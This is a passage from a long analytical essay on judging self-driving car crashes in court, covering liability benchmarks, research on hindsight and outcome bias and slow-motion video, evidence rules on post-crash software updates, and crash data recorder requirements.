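The choice of T₁ is a weak point because people mark it by hand, following guidelines. When a child comes out from behind a parked car, the surprise could begin when the top of her head appears above the bonnet or when she steps into the lane. If these moments are 0.3 seconds apart, the choice could change the benchmark impact from 7 mph to 14 mph, as in the invented example. A court should therefore ask for the result under each plausible starting point.

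Scanlon and colleagues tested the whole model on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. When they replaced one of the original drivers with Waymo's software, another road user still forced it into an emergency in 16 cases. They then ran NIEON through the same emergencies. Waymo's software avoided 12 of the collisions and NIEON avoided 10. Compared with the original crashes, Waymo's software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%.

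These results suggest that an attentive driver could have prevented many of the deaths, but not that real attentive drivers would have braked when NIEON did. A lead of two collisions in 16 is also small. A better check would compare NIEON with people whose reactions are known, as Olleja and colleagues did with the UN models. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) describes such a test of a different model, using the responses of 52 people in a driving simulator. The researchers counted only each person's first emergency, because reaction times and collision rates changed once people knew what to expect. A benchmark based on repeated trials might therefore reflect foresight that drivers would not have on the road.

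As in Santa Monica, NIEON always starts with the speed and position of the car under test. Scanlon and colleagues distinguish conflict avoidance, such as slowing down where the view is blocked, from collision avoidance, which is braking or swerving after a danger appears. NIEON measures only collision avoidance.

Judging the car's approach requires another comparison, between the risk that slowing down removes and the time it takes. In *Evolution of the Reasonable Automated Vehicle*, the lawyer Bryant Smith calculates that if a pedestrian's life is valued at $10 million, removing a 0.01% chance of killing someone is worth $1,000, and removing a one-in-a-billion chance is worth one cent. Slowing from 17 to 12 mph for 100 feet delays a passenger by about 1.7 seconds, which costs roughly a cent if their time is worth $20 an hour. On those figures, a car should slow down for almost any gap that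 might hide a child.

Smith then asks, "Do you actually drive that cautiously?" Hardly anyone does, and the calculation leaves out the time lost by people queuing behind. But even with 20 people waiting, slowing down outside a school is worthwhile if it prevents one death in 40 million passes. Drivers' usual behavior is therefore a poor guide to a reasonable approach speed.

### The reasonable computer

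In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), law professor Ryan Abbott proposes comparing machines with people at first, and later comparing both with machines. He thinks the present rules discourage safer technology because a manufacturer faces strict liability where a human driver would be liable only for negligence. Automation then costs more in damages, even when it prevents accidents.

In Abbott's first stage, a supplier could escape strict liability by proving that its machine was safer on average than a person. A court would then ask whether the machine's act was negligent, without examining its design, and the supplier would pay if it was negligent. The machine would also have to be safer than a person in actual use. If a company predicted one death every 200 million miles and its cars caused one every 50 million, strict liability would return.

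The later stage would begin once safer machines were available at a reasonable price. Abbott imagines a person driving at 40 mph who hits a child running out 150 feet ahead. If an automated car would have stopped in 100 feet, the driver would be liable, even if no human could have reacted in time. Drivers would be exempt if a suitable machine was unavailable or too expensive. Courts would also compare automated cars with one another, so a jury in a case about a self-driving Audi might hear how quickly a self-driving Volvo would have stopped.

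Abbott expects drivers to complain that this punishes people for doing their best. He replies that the law already does so. Since the 1837 English case *Vaughan v. Menlove*, courts have refused to lower the standard of care for people with poor judgment, and a driver with slow reflexes gets no allowance today. The reason a driver failed to stop makes no difference to the victim.

This is a good answer for someone who could easily have taken a robotaxi, but less convincing for a farm worker who needs an old pickup to reach a field that no automated service covers. Abbott's exemptions would probably protect that worker, but courts would then have to examine people's finances and travel options after ordinary crashes. His rule would also make nearly every human driver pay for nearly every accident they cause. If that is the aim, a legislature could simply require drivers to carry insurance that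 pays without proof of fault.

The benchmark would also be hard to define. Abbott argues that computers are more predictable than people, so a court could work out what the reasonable computer would have done. But different companies' systems may respond differently to the same child, and an update can change how each one behaves. As Abbott recognises, a court would have to choose between the average system, the usual one and the safest. It would also have to decide which version of the software to use. The benchmark is harder to work out for driving systems that learn from data than his example of a known stopping distance suggests.

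The early stage could also excuse a machine for performing far below its own abilities. Suppose a fault delays the car in the invented example by 0.6 seconds instead of 0.2, so that it hits the pedestrian at about 16 mph instead of 7. A jury that thinks a reasonable person would have needed a full second could still find no negligence, because that person would not have braked at all. Abbott would normally accept this result until automated cars were practical to use, because he does not want to hold a machine to a higher standard than a human defendant. Strict liability would be more likely to cover the fault.

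### A duty of care for the computer driver

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, safety engineer Philip Koopman and law professor William Widen (2024) also want to judge how the computer drives. They say that the "computer driver" must drive as carefully as a prudent person would. Abbott would replace strict liability with negligence for machines with a good average, while Koopman and Widen treat careful driving as one of several requirements, alongside a good average, industry safety standards and fair treatment of different road users.

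If a computer driver owed the same duty of care as a human driver, it would be negligent for rolling through a stop sign whenever a person would be. An injured cyclist could show the jury a video of the car at the sign, without hiring experts to find the fault among millions of learned parameters. In practice the manufacturer would have to be liable for the breach, since a computer has no money to pay damages.

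One objection is that a human standard is too low for a machine with better senses. A laser sensor may detect a cyclist on an unlit road at 100 metres, where a prudent person could not. Courts could address this by counting the machine's abilities among the circumstances. American negligence law already expects people with unusual skill or knowledge to use it, so a racing driver is expected to respond to a skid that an ordinary driver could not have controlled. The car with the 0.6-second fault would also fall below this standard.

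The human standard can also be too harsh, because machines make errors that people almost never make, such as mistaking a green balloon for a traffic light. A company would lose every such case, even if its cars prevented many more crashes than they caused. But a driver who has avoided a hundred accidents still has to pay for one caused by carelessness. If the cars do prevent that many crashes, the company should also have fewer claims to pay than human drivers and their insurers would.

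Comparing the car with the best feasible design, as courts do when they look for a design defect, avoids the need to imagine a human. This comparison works well for judging the approach speed, because the developer chose that behaviour or trained the car to produce it. But after a crash, somebody can always think of a change that would have prevented it. A car that stopped at every gap between parked cars would have saved the pedestrian, but it would also cause rear-end crashes and might lead passengers to go back to using their own cars. Whoever proposes an alternative should have to show how it performs across many situations, including those in which the original car did well.

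A fair comparison must also separate the driving software from the rest of the car. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars with 10% fewer deaths than the general fleet, entirely because they have automatic emergency braking that many older cars lack. The computer driver might still be worse than a person driving the same car. They call this a "risk subsidy" because the benefit of one safety feature hides the harm done by another. They cite a 2023 analysis in which Goodall estimated that early users of one automation feature had 11% more crashes with it on than with it off.

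### Does a good record excuse a bad act?

Waymo has a strong overall record. The Department for Transport cites the company's own research on 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, which found 85% fewer serious injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The department also cites a separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury. That study also relied on data from Waymo, but claims are a useful check because people who have been hit have good reason to file them.

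Koopman and Widen criticize how such comparisons handle the baseline, the number of miles and the people who are harmed. Human crash rates vary greatly with the road, the weather, the age of the car and the driver. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest. A company can look better merely because it drives newer cars on easier streets, so the value of Waymo's figures depends on how well the company matched these conditions. Even a perfectly matched comparison with average drivers would not show that the cars are as safe as careful and competent drivers.

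When Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies were claiming perhaps one to three million miles each, far too few to draw conclusions about deaths. Waymo's later research covers 56.7 million miles, and its reported 85% reduction in serious injury crashes is hard to dismiss as luck. Deaths are harder to judge. At the American average Koopman and Widen give, one death per 74 million miles, human drivers would have had about 0.8 deaths over that distance. Zero deaths would therefore have proved little, and a single death would have put the fleet above the human average. Waymo has also changed its software over those miles, so some of the evidence concerns versions no longer in use.

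An average can also hide who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that halves road deaths, but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses. Few people would accept that, especially if a reasonably cheap change could protect the children. To guard against this in Waymo's testing, Kusano and colleagues require the software to match or beat NIEON within each group of similar conflicts, and separately for vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. They also count a collision with a child as a serious injury event once the estimated risk of serious injury reaches 1.5%, compared with 10% for other pedestrians. They do not require the software to win every individual test, which they consider impractical.

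Abbott seems more willing to accept added risk to one group in exchange for greater safety overall. He says that if automated cars hit fewer vehicles overall but more white ones, the supplier should still get the benefit of negligence law, as long as the collisions with white cars were not unusually harmful. That condition matters because children at a bus stop face far greater harm than the owner of a white car. Even in Abbott's system, a good average safety record determines only which legal rule applies, so a victim could still win by showing that the car drove carelessly in the collision at issue.

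Courts don't excuse a person's mistake because of a good overall record. A bus driver with 30 years of safe driving is still liable for running a red light, and American rules of evidence generally prevent drivers from using evidence of a careful character to prove they drove carefully on a particular occasion. A fleet's record deserves more weight than a person's character, because thousands of cars run the same software and their record shows how it handles similar situations. That record can help a regulator decide whether the cars should stay on the road, and help a court decide whether a crash was isolated or part of a pattern.

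A company's safety record is a good defence when the behaviour that caused the crash also prevents other crashes. Suppose a self-driving car brakes hard for a plastic bag that looks like a crouching child, and the van behind hits the car. If making the car less sensitive would prevent 10 crashes like this but injure 20 children, the company has a good reason not to change it. Waymo cannot use the same defence for driving past stopped school buses unless it can show that stopping for them would make its cars more dangerous elsewhere.

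## What goes wrong when people judge a fast decision in hindsight?

Whichever benchmark a court chooses, the people who apply it already know that somebody was hurt. Experiments since the 1970s have found that knowing this makes the harm seem easier to foresee, and later ones suggest that slow-motion video can make a reflex look deliberate. People also tend to blame a machine more than a person for the same crash, though this is less clearly a mistake.

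Knowing how things turned out can mislead people in two ways, as Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues (2020) explain in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability*. Hindsight bias makes a past event seem more foreseeable or inevitable than it was, and outcome bias makes a decision seem worse because it ended badly.

Suppose an engineer approves a software release after tests put the risk of a certain failure at one in 10,000, and the failure then kills somebody. A juror who believes the engineer should have expected a risk of one in 100 has hindsight bias. A juror who accepts the figure of one in 10,000, but condemns an approval they would have called sensible if nobody had died, has outcome bias. Better evidence about the original risk could correct the hindsight bias but not the outcome bias.

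### The drawbridge experiment

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the first experiments on hindsight bias in 1975. In one, people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and estimated how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those who were told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than those who were told no outcome. Fischhoff called this "creeping determinism", because events come to look as though they had to happen.

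Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) applied the idea to negligence in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. In winter, when the river was usually frozen, the city could pay an operator $100,000 to watch for floods and raise the bridge. A flood would cause about $1 million of damage. Under Learned Hand's formula, hiring the operator was worth the money only if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year.

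Twenty-five of the students acted as members of a planning committee and decided whether to hire the operator. The other 51 acted as jurors. They heard almost the same evidence, but they also learned that the city had not hired one and that a loose barge and ice had jammed under the bridge in its first winter, flooding a bakery. The judge told them to estimate the risk from what the city could have known before the flood.

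Six of the 25 committee members (24%) wanted to hire the operator, but 29 of the 51 jurors (57%) held the city liable for not hiring the operator. The jurors also estimated a higher flood risk.

The judge warned 25 of the jurors that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events could have turned out differently. Fourteen of them (56.0%) held the city liable, compared with 15 of the 26 jurors who heard no warning (57.7%). A modest benefit could easily go undetected in groups this small, but the warning clearly did not solve the problem.

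The evidence in the case was close to the 10% threshold, so a small rise in a juror's estimate could reverse the verdict. This probably widened the gap between committee and jurors. The river had risen to dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, or about 8%, though never as high as the new bridge. A retired dock inspector thought that boats had broken loose four or five times in 40 years, which is 10% to 12.5%, but he could not recall the occasions. The effect might be smaller in a case where the risk was obviously tiny or large, though those cases are more likely to settle before trial.

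Kamin and Rachlinski also acknowledge that the students worked alone instead of deliberating as a jury, and that nobody told them which side had to prove its case. Some jurors may have decided on liability first and then picked an estimate to match. Among people who reached the same decision, the average estimates were close, at 16% for committee members who wanted the operator and 18% for jurors who held the city liable.

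The city had plenty of time to decide, so it was more like a developer than a driver. Like the city, a company that decides not to slow its cars beside parked vans is declining a precaution against an event that may never happen. If a child then dies, a jury may find the decision careless even if most of its members would have made the same one beforehand.

### Are judges any better?

Some evidence suggests that hindsight biases even professional judges. Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan gave 84 German judges a case of possible criminal negligence, but told only some of them about the harm that followed. Those judges thought the harm more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence, according to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*. The 84 judges were fairly young, with an average age of 31, but all had trial experience.

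Oeberst and Goeckenjan also asked whether harm of some kind was foreseeable, and found no significant difference between the two groups' answers. A court might therefore do better to ask whether a child could run out near a school than whether this child would run out from behind that Suburban. The result is tentative, though, because the researchers suspected that the judges who knew the outcome were still thinking of it when they answered the general question.

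In two studies, Strohmaier and colleagues asked 1,729 legal professionals, including judges and lawyers, to evaluate a company director's decisions. Participants who knew that the company had later gone bankrupt thought the bankruptcy more foreseeable (hindsight bias) and judged the director's actions more harshly (outcome bias).

Judges have resisted hindsight in other experiments. Strohmaier and colleagues cite one in which judges ignored what the police had found in a search when deciding whether there had been good enough grounds for it. American judges often face that question, and they know that the result of a search cannot justify it. The same discipline may have helped in *Barnes*, where the gun under the driver's seat did not form part of the ruling. Few judges have had similar practice in ignoring a crash when they assess software.

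### What slow motion does

John Lewis shot and killed a police officer in a Philadelphia Dunkin' Donuts in 2007. On appeal, his lawyer argued that repeated slow-motion replays had made a reflex look intentional to the jury. The court rejected this argument, but Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016) describes experiments by Eugene Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse that support it.

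The first four experiments in *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent* involved 1,610 people, according to its abstract. Participants watched either surveillance footage of a murder or video of a violent tackle in professional American football, at normal speed or slowed down. Those who saw the slow version thought the action was more intentional. In the football experiment, they also thought the tackler had more of a plan and more opportunity to avoid hitting the other player's helmet, according to Chicago Booth's *Viewing video in slow motion makes action appear more intentional*.

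The researchers used the participants' answers about the murder to simulate 1,000 juries of 12 people. At normal speed, 39 juries were unanimous for conviction before any discussion, compared with 150 in slow motion. This fourfold difference comes from a smaller change in each juror's probability of convicting. If jurors vote independently and each convicts with probability p, all 12 convict with probability p¹², so 39 in 1,000 corresponds to p = 76% and 150 in 1,000 to p = 85%. Real jurors deliberate before giving a verdict, so the simulation does not show that slow motion would quadruple convictions.

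Slow motion seems to bias viewers by making them feel that the person had more time to act. Telling them how much time had really passed weakened the effect but did not remove it. In further experiments with 2,737 people, showing both speeds reduced the bias. But people who saw both were still just under twice as likely to vote for first-degree murder, apparently compared with people who saw only normal speed (Medical Xpress, 2016).

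Studies of football referees have produced mixed results. In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, slow motion increased the odds that referees would choose a more severe punishment, such as a red card instead of a yellow. But *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?* reports no significant overall difference in how elite officials judged intent across playback speeds. Those officials have watched thousands of tackles both in slow motion and at normal speed, whereas a juror who has never seen a shooting is probably more like the people in Caruso's experiments.

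These results give some support to Judge Bumatay's complaint about slowing down the video of the Hernandez shooting, because slow motion is a poor way to judge how much time Officer McBride had to notice Hernandez's position. But the judges also needed to know whether Hernandez was on the ground before the last two shots, and slow motion is a good way to find out.

Camera position also affects how people judge a decision. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage* describes an experiment in which 250 people watched real incidents filmed by a camera on the officer's body or on a police car. They rated the officers' actions as less intentional in the body-camera footage, with an average score of 5.1 against 5.6, and recommended less punishment, probably because the person wearing a body camera hardly appears in the footage. A robotaxi's own cameras likewise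 show the child and the road but little of the car, while a school's security camera shows the car hitting the child. The NTSB has both kinds of video for the Santa Monica case.

### Replaying a machine's data

Lawyers can slow a machine's records down much further than a video of a shooting. If a car saved 10 images a second, it recorded 20 in the last two seconds before a crash. An expert who spends 30 seconds explaining each image takes 10 minutes to cover those two seconds.

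Frame-by-frame review is partly fair to a machine. Software processes each image, so it makes sense to ask what it had calculated by the seventh one, though not what Felix thought in a particular tenth of a second. But the car may not have been able to do anything useful by then. At 17 mph it moves about 2.5 feet between images, and its brakes still need time and distance to stop it. A jury that studies the images at leisure may forget this.

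Hindsight can also change how people read the data. Suppose a label on the seventh image gives a 30% chance that a shape beside a Suburban is a pedestrian. Viewers who know that a girl stepped out will probably conclude that the car saw her and kept going. They would read the label differently if they had also watched 50 earlier drives on which the same software gave a bin or a shadow the same score.

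Caruso and his colleagues studied judgments of human intent, so their results do not show that people blame software more after watching it in slow motion. Viewers may instead blame the company for building a car that seemed to have time to stop but didn't. Until somebody tests this, a court could reasonably show the recording at normal speed first, keep a clock on the screen, and use still frames only to settle particular facts. Showing both speeds will not fully correct the impression of extra time, so an expert should also calculate the last moment when braking could have prevented the collision.

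### Do people judge machines more harshly?

*Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) presented accident scenarios to 967 sitting judges from the United States and Canada. In the main scenario, a taxi hit a woman without braking as she crossed a road illegally and glanced at her phone. A flash of light from a mirrored building had made the road ahead look clear. Some judges read that the flash fooled a human driver, and others read that it fooled a self-driving car's sensors. All of the judges read that human-driven and self-driving cars had similar accident rates.

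In this part of the research, 531 judges divided the fault between the woman and the taxi. Another 436 judges read about a man hit in a crosswalk. The taxi company had accepted full liability, and the judges only had to decide how much to award for his pain and suffering.

| Judges' decisions | Self-driving taxi | Human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of fault given to the taxi | 52% | 43% |
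| Judges who gave the taxi at least half the fault | 67% | 51% |
| Mean award for pain and suffering | $330,000 | $256,000 |
| Median award | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Judges who awarded nothing | 6% | 13% |

The nine-point difference in fault can determine whether the woman gets anything. Under the rules in the three states involved, a pedestrian who is more to blame than the driver recovers nothing. If her losses were $10,000, a judge who put 52% of the fault on the taxi would award her $5,200, while one who put 43% on it would award her nothing.

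The size of the gap also depended on the human driver's name. Judges gave 39% of the fault to a driver called Brad, 43% to one called DeShawn and 47% to one called Bonnie. Bonnie's share was not statistically different from the car's. Some of the apparent penalty for machines may therefore reflect how leniently judges treat certain men.

The damages result is less secure. The median award was the same in both cases, but a few very large awards raised the mean for the self-driving taxi, and more judges awarded nothing against the human driver. The difference in awards was still statistically significant after Rachlinski and Wistrich adjusted for this uneven spread. However, more than a fifth of the judges did not name a figure, many because they thought they had too little information.

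Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) found an exception to the pattern. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, they showed 206 people in Britain six illustrated road incidents, each with three endings: a near-miss, a minor accident and an accident with injuries. Half the participants read that an experienced driver was in control, and half read that an autonomous system was. Both were described as having an "impeccable safety record".

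In five of the six scenarios, people blamed the machine more than the human driver. In the sixth, which involved pedestrians and a stopped bus, they blamed the driver more. The researchers thought a person should guess that passengers getting off a bus may cross the road, and that participants did not expect a machine to do the same.

They tested this explanation on another 200 people by varying the warning signs. In one version, a pedestrian at the kerb faced the road and looked both ways before stepping out. In the other, the pedestrian faced away from the road and stepped backwards into it. People tended to blame the human driver more when the warning was strong and the machine more when it was weak. The effect was small, but it fits the idea that people expect quick reactions from machines and foresight from humans.

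The line of cars outside the school in Santa Monica was a strong warning of this kind. Going by the Cardiff results, the public might blame a human driver more than a robotaxi for passing the cars at 17 mph. That judgment would be a poor guide for a court, because a robotaxi's developer can give the car a map of every school and a rule for driving past one.

The Cardiff participants blamed machines more than humans only when the incident ended in an accident. After near-misses, the difference disappeared in the first experiment and tended to reverse in the second. The extra blame for machines may therefore depend partly on outcome bias. If so, investigators who judged near-misses alongside crashes might treat machines more evenly.

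*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two studies, with 198 and 317 people, on blame for driving mistakes that ended in crashes. In the second study, participants blamed both human and automated drivers most for mistakes in simple situations, with an average of about 73 out of 100, compared with 61 in unfamiliar situations and 47 in complex ones. An unfamiliar situation might require an illegal move across the central line to get round a stationary vehicle. Participants blamed the machine more than the human driver in unfamiliar situations too, although the researchers had expected them to be more forgiving of machines there because current systems have difficulty with unusual situations.

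The two teams also disagree about the reason. The Cardiff team's explanation is that people blame machines more when they expect machines to do better. But participants in the second study by Franklin and colleagues said they had expected the machine to make more mistakes than the human. They answered after reading several stories about crashes, so their answer may not reflect their general view of machines. Franklin and his colleagues think people may hold machines to a higher standard even if they doubt machines can meet it, but their data cannot confirm this.

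However, several studies have found that people blame the human more than the machine when the two share control of a car. The way people assign blame may also have changed since robotaxis became familiar in some American cities. Rachlinski and Wistrich described their scenario as "still the stuff of science fiction" and thought the effect might fade as self-driving cars became common.

### Is it wrong to expect more of a machine?

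Rachlinski and Wistrich call their results evidence of bias, but they concede that judges may be right to hold autonomous vehicles to a higher standard. A human driver dazzled by a flash has made a momentary error, but the same error by a car may come from a fault that its developer should have found, since mirrored buildings are common and engineers can test sensors against glare. The judges had no evidence about testing, but they could reasonably suspect that somebody had overlooked something.

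A company can match the average accident rate while ignoring a cheap fix for glare, so the equal accident rates in the scenario do not settle whether it deserves more blame. If the judges reasoned this way, the extra nine points of fault are a fair response to the time developers have to prepare.

This reasoning cannot justify higher damages for pain and suffering. The man's neck hurt just as much whoever was driving, the company had already accepted full liability, and the same company owned both kinds of taxi. The judges may have imagined that the self-driving car hit him faster, because human drivers often brake at the last moment. They may also have wanted to punish the company, but damages for pain and suffering are meant to compensate the victim.

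A legislature can openly decide to treat crashes by automated cars differently from crashes by human drivers. Germany, for example, doubled the maximum liability for deaths and injuries when it legalised automated driving. Rachlinski and Wistrich see this as a sign that the German government regards such crashes as more serious. A higher limit also lets badly injured people recover more of their losses, which is a good reason for it even if a machine's crash is no worse than a person's. Either way, companies know the rule in advance, whereas they cannot know about a judge's unspoken suspicion of machines.

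### Which remedies work?

Telling people to ignore what they know about the outcome is easy, but it is one of the weakest remedies. The warning in the drawbridge experiment made almost no difference, and Kamin and Rachlinski cite earlier studies in which urging people to try harder, or rewarding them for unbiased answers, also failed. The more successful studies made participants write down reasons why events might have gone differently. Courts could ask jurors to do this on the verdict form, although Kamin and Rachlinski did not test such a form.

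In *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, Kneer and Skoczen ran ten experiments with 2,043 people and compared three remedies for hindsight bias. In one scenario, a strawberry farmer spends money on the workers' kitchens instead of protecting their lodgings from floods. Participants who read that a flood had killed three people thought a flood had been more likely, and the farmer more negligent, than those who read that the river had stayed low.

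Asking participants to estimate the risk before they learned the outcome, or to consider other possible outcomes, helped somewhat. Having an expert state how likely harm had been beforehand helped most. Courts can use this remedy more easily with machines than with people, because a developer may have measured the risk before release. If the developer recorded that its car hit a child in 40 of 10,000 simulated cases, jurors do not have to guess the risk after a child has died. But the expert must also check that the simulations were realistic, since the company has an interest in a low number.

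Giving jurors a reliable probability of harm will not remove outcome bias. In the first of Kneer and Skoczen's experiments, the outcome affected blame almost entirely by changing how likely harm seemed and how negligent the farmer looked. But about two-thirds of the outcome's effect on punishment did not depend on either of these judgments. Jurors who accept a figure of 40 in 10,000 may therefore still punish the company more severely because somebody died.

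Withholding the outcome would be the most complete remedy. American lawyers have proposed splitting a trial so that the jury decides whether the defendant was careless before it learns what happened. Some studies have found that dividing trials into stages reduces findings of liability. But jurors can guess that something went wrong, because people rarely end up in court otherwise. German law also rules out this approach for criminal negligence, because judges must decide whether the particular harm was foreseeable. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest that an expert witness could instead work from only the information the defendant had at the time. This would fail in a famous case because the expert would recognise it.

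Driverless cars make this kind of blind review much more practical. An investigator could take the recording of a fatal approach, stop it before the child appears, and mix it with 50 recordings of the same software passing other queues without incident. Experts would rate the speed in each recording without knowing which approach ended in a death. If they rated the fatal approach no worse than the others, its speed was normal for that software. They might still think all 51 approaches were too fast, which would be a criticism of the design.

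Some lawyers would rather lower the standard of care to compensate for hindsight bias. American courts do something similar for company directors, seldom second-guessing their honest business decisions. But shareholders choose to take on a company's risks and can profit from them, whereas a child crossing the road does neither. Bigus and Georgiou raise another objection in *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias*, a mathematical model of company auditors. Auditors who expect biased judges will probably take more care than is worthwhile, and neither capping damages nor limiting liability to gross negligence generally corrects this. A developer might likewise make its cars brake when they don't need to, and if the model applies to developers, a cap on damages would not generally prevent that.

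### Later repairs and software updates

What a company does after a crash can also influence a jury. If Waymo reprogrammed its cars to pass school queues at 12 mph, jurors might conclude that it should have done so earlier. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which applies in American federal courts, when a defendant takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the other side cannot use it to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning.

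The rule exists partly so that companies will not delay repairs for fear of how the repairs will look in court, and partly because people learn from accidents. In 1869 the English judge Baron Bramwell rejected the notion that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before".

The rule has exceptions. If a company claims that a safer design was impossible, the injured person can use the later change to show that one was feasible. California's Supreme Court went further in *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), holding that the state's version of the rule does not apply to strict liability claims over defective products. Jurors in a California state court might therefore hear about an update that a federal court would exclude.

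Lawmakers wrote these rules on later measures with occasional repairs in mind, such as a new handrail or a redesigned gearbox. A developer may update its software every few weeks, so an update made after one crash may already be in place before another. Waymo's update of 17 November 2025 would count as a later measure in a lawsuit over a school-bus incident on 1 November, but not in one over an incident that December, where it would be useful evidence that the company knew about the problem.

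Whether to exclude evidence of an update is harder to decide when engineers finished it before a crash but had not yet installed it on the car. The update was installed after the crash, which favours excluding it. But the company had already decided to make the change and learned nothing from the crash, so the usual reason for excluding the evidence is weak. A court should at least let the injured person show that the company had the safer version ready and ask why it waited.

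An update can also fix the cause of an earlier crash unintentionally. If engineers retrain the whole system on more data, for example, it may brake earlier for children. The federal rule depends on whether the change would have made the injury less likely, regardless of why the company made it. Investigators can often check the effect by running the new software on a recording of the crash. Many courts treat a company's tests and investigations separately from the repair, so jurors might see the results of such a test even when the update is inadmissible.

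The rule does not bind regulators, who need to know whether a repair worked, as NHTSA does with Waymo's school-bus fix. Some courts also admit evidence of changes that a regulator required, since the company would have had to make them anyway.

### When the outcome is evidence

A bad outcome can be a good reason to think that the risk was higher than it had seemed. Suppose that before the Duluth flood, the best available evidence made annual risks of 5% and 15% equally plausible, for an average of 10%. A flood in the first winter is three times as likely if the true risk is 15% as it is if the true risk is 5%, so the flood raises the probability that 15% is right from one-half to three-quarters. The best estimate becomes 0.75 × 15% + 0.25 × 5% = 12.5%. A juror who raised the estimate from 10% to 12.5% would have reasoned correctly about the river, and the new estimate would have been above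 the threshold for hiring the operator.

Kamin and Rachlinski's results also do not show that the committee was right. They point out that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened, in which case the flood would have corrected a mistake. But their jurors had to judge the city by what it could have known beforehand, and in this example that estimate is still 10%. It is therefore unfair to judge the city by an estimate revised after the flood, even though revising it is rational.

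Kneer and Skoczen offer another reason to think the effect is largely a bias. They describe two careful drivers, one of whom kills a child who jumps into the road while the other gets to work without incident. People who hear about only one of the drivers blame the unlucky one more, but most people who see both cases side by side judge the drivers equally. If they thought the death was evidence of worse driving, they should still have blamed the unlucky driver more.

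A crash can reveal more about software than about a driver, because the same fault may be present in thousands of cars. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that an update has a fault that raises the rate at which cars pass stopped school buses from one in 10,000 to one in 100. If the first car to meet a stopped bus drives past it, the probability of the fault rises to 0.1 × 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.0001), or about 92%. A regulator would be right to act on that probability, regardless of what the engineer could have known before the release.

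The calculation changes if the violation comes from a fleet that has encountered 10,000 buses. Sound software would then produce about one violation and the faulty version about 100, so a single violation is reassuring. A video of one car passing one bus looks the same in either case, so NHTSA's question about how often Waymo's cars had driven through school zones is as important as its request for the video.

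## What must the machine record, and what can the record prove?

To judge a split-second decision without hindsight, an investigator must work out what the system had reason to know at each instant and what it could still have done. Lawyers can question a driver or a police officer about this, but they can't question a car. SAE International's *J3197_202107 Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended practice for recorders, notes that with no human driver, the driving system may be "the only witness" of a collision. The investigation then depends on what data the car saved and who has them.

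### The data an investigator needs

Six kinds of data would let an expert reconstruct the last seconds of an approach like the one in Santa Monica:

- Raw sensor data, such as camera images and laser measurements, which show what the car could have detected, including anything the software missed.
- The objects the software detected, with a confidence score for each, since the right response depends on how sure the software was.
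- The paths the software predicted for those objects, such as whether it expected a girl beside a Suburban to stay there or cross.
- The action the software chose, the alternatives it rejected, and the times at which the brakes received the command and responded.
- The software version, with the map and settings in use, so that an expert can run the same program again.
- Alerts to people and their replies, which show whether a safety driver or remote agent had a real chance to step in.

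If a car saves only the objects it detected, the record will not show a child it missed. If it saves only video, jurors will see the child and may assume that the software recognised her too. The camera's clock and the brakes' clock must also agree. At 17 mph, a difference of 0.3 seconds between them puts the car about 7.5 feet from where it was.

### American recorders and crash reports

An event data recorder saves a car's speed, braking and other data from the seconds around a crash. American law does not require cars to have one, but it sets standards for those that manufacturers install, and nearly all new cars have them. The 2006 standard required recorders to save the last five seconds before a crash, with two readings a second. NHTSA later found that five seconds was often too short to capture important manoeuvres at junctions, so in December 2024 it extended the period to 20 seconds,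 with ten readings a second.

Carmakers objected that longer recordings need more memory, and more backup power to save the data if the crash cuts the electricity. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a rule published in May, gives them more time. A quarter of each large manufacturer's vehicles with recorders must comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, opposed the delay, arguing that the change needs only minor software updates and a little more memory.

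At 17 mph, a 20-second recording would cover about 500 feet of the approach. But an event data recorder might have saved nothing in Santa Monica. The recorder must save data when the car's speed changes by at least 5 mph within 0.15 seconds, or when an airbag or similar device fires. These triggers suit crashes that endanger people inside the car, but a 30 kg child slows a two-tonne car by only about 0.1 mph, and even hard braking changes its speed by less than 3 mph in 0.15 seconds.

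NHTSA's crash reporting order, a separate rule in force since 2021, requires companies to report crashes in which the automated system was on at the time or within the previous 30 seconds. A company therefore cannot avoid reporting a crash because the system handed control back just before impact. Under the current version, set out in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. For fully automated vehicles, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needed towing. Most lesser crashes involving those vehicles go into a monthly report, but companies may leave out some minor ones, such as when another car bumps a stationary robotaxi and causes less than $1,000 of damage.

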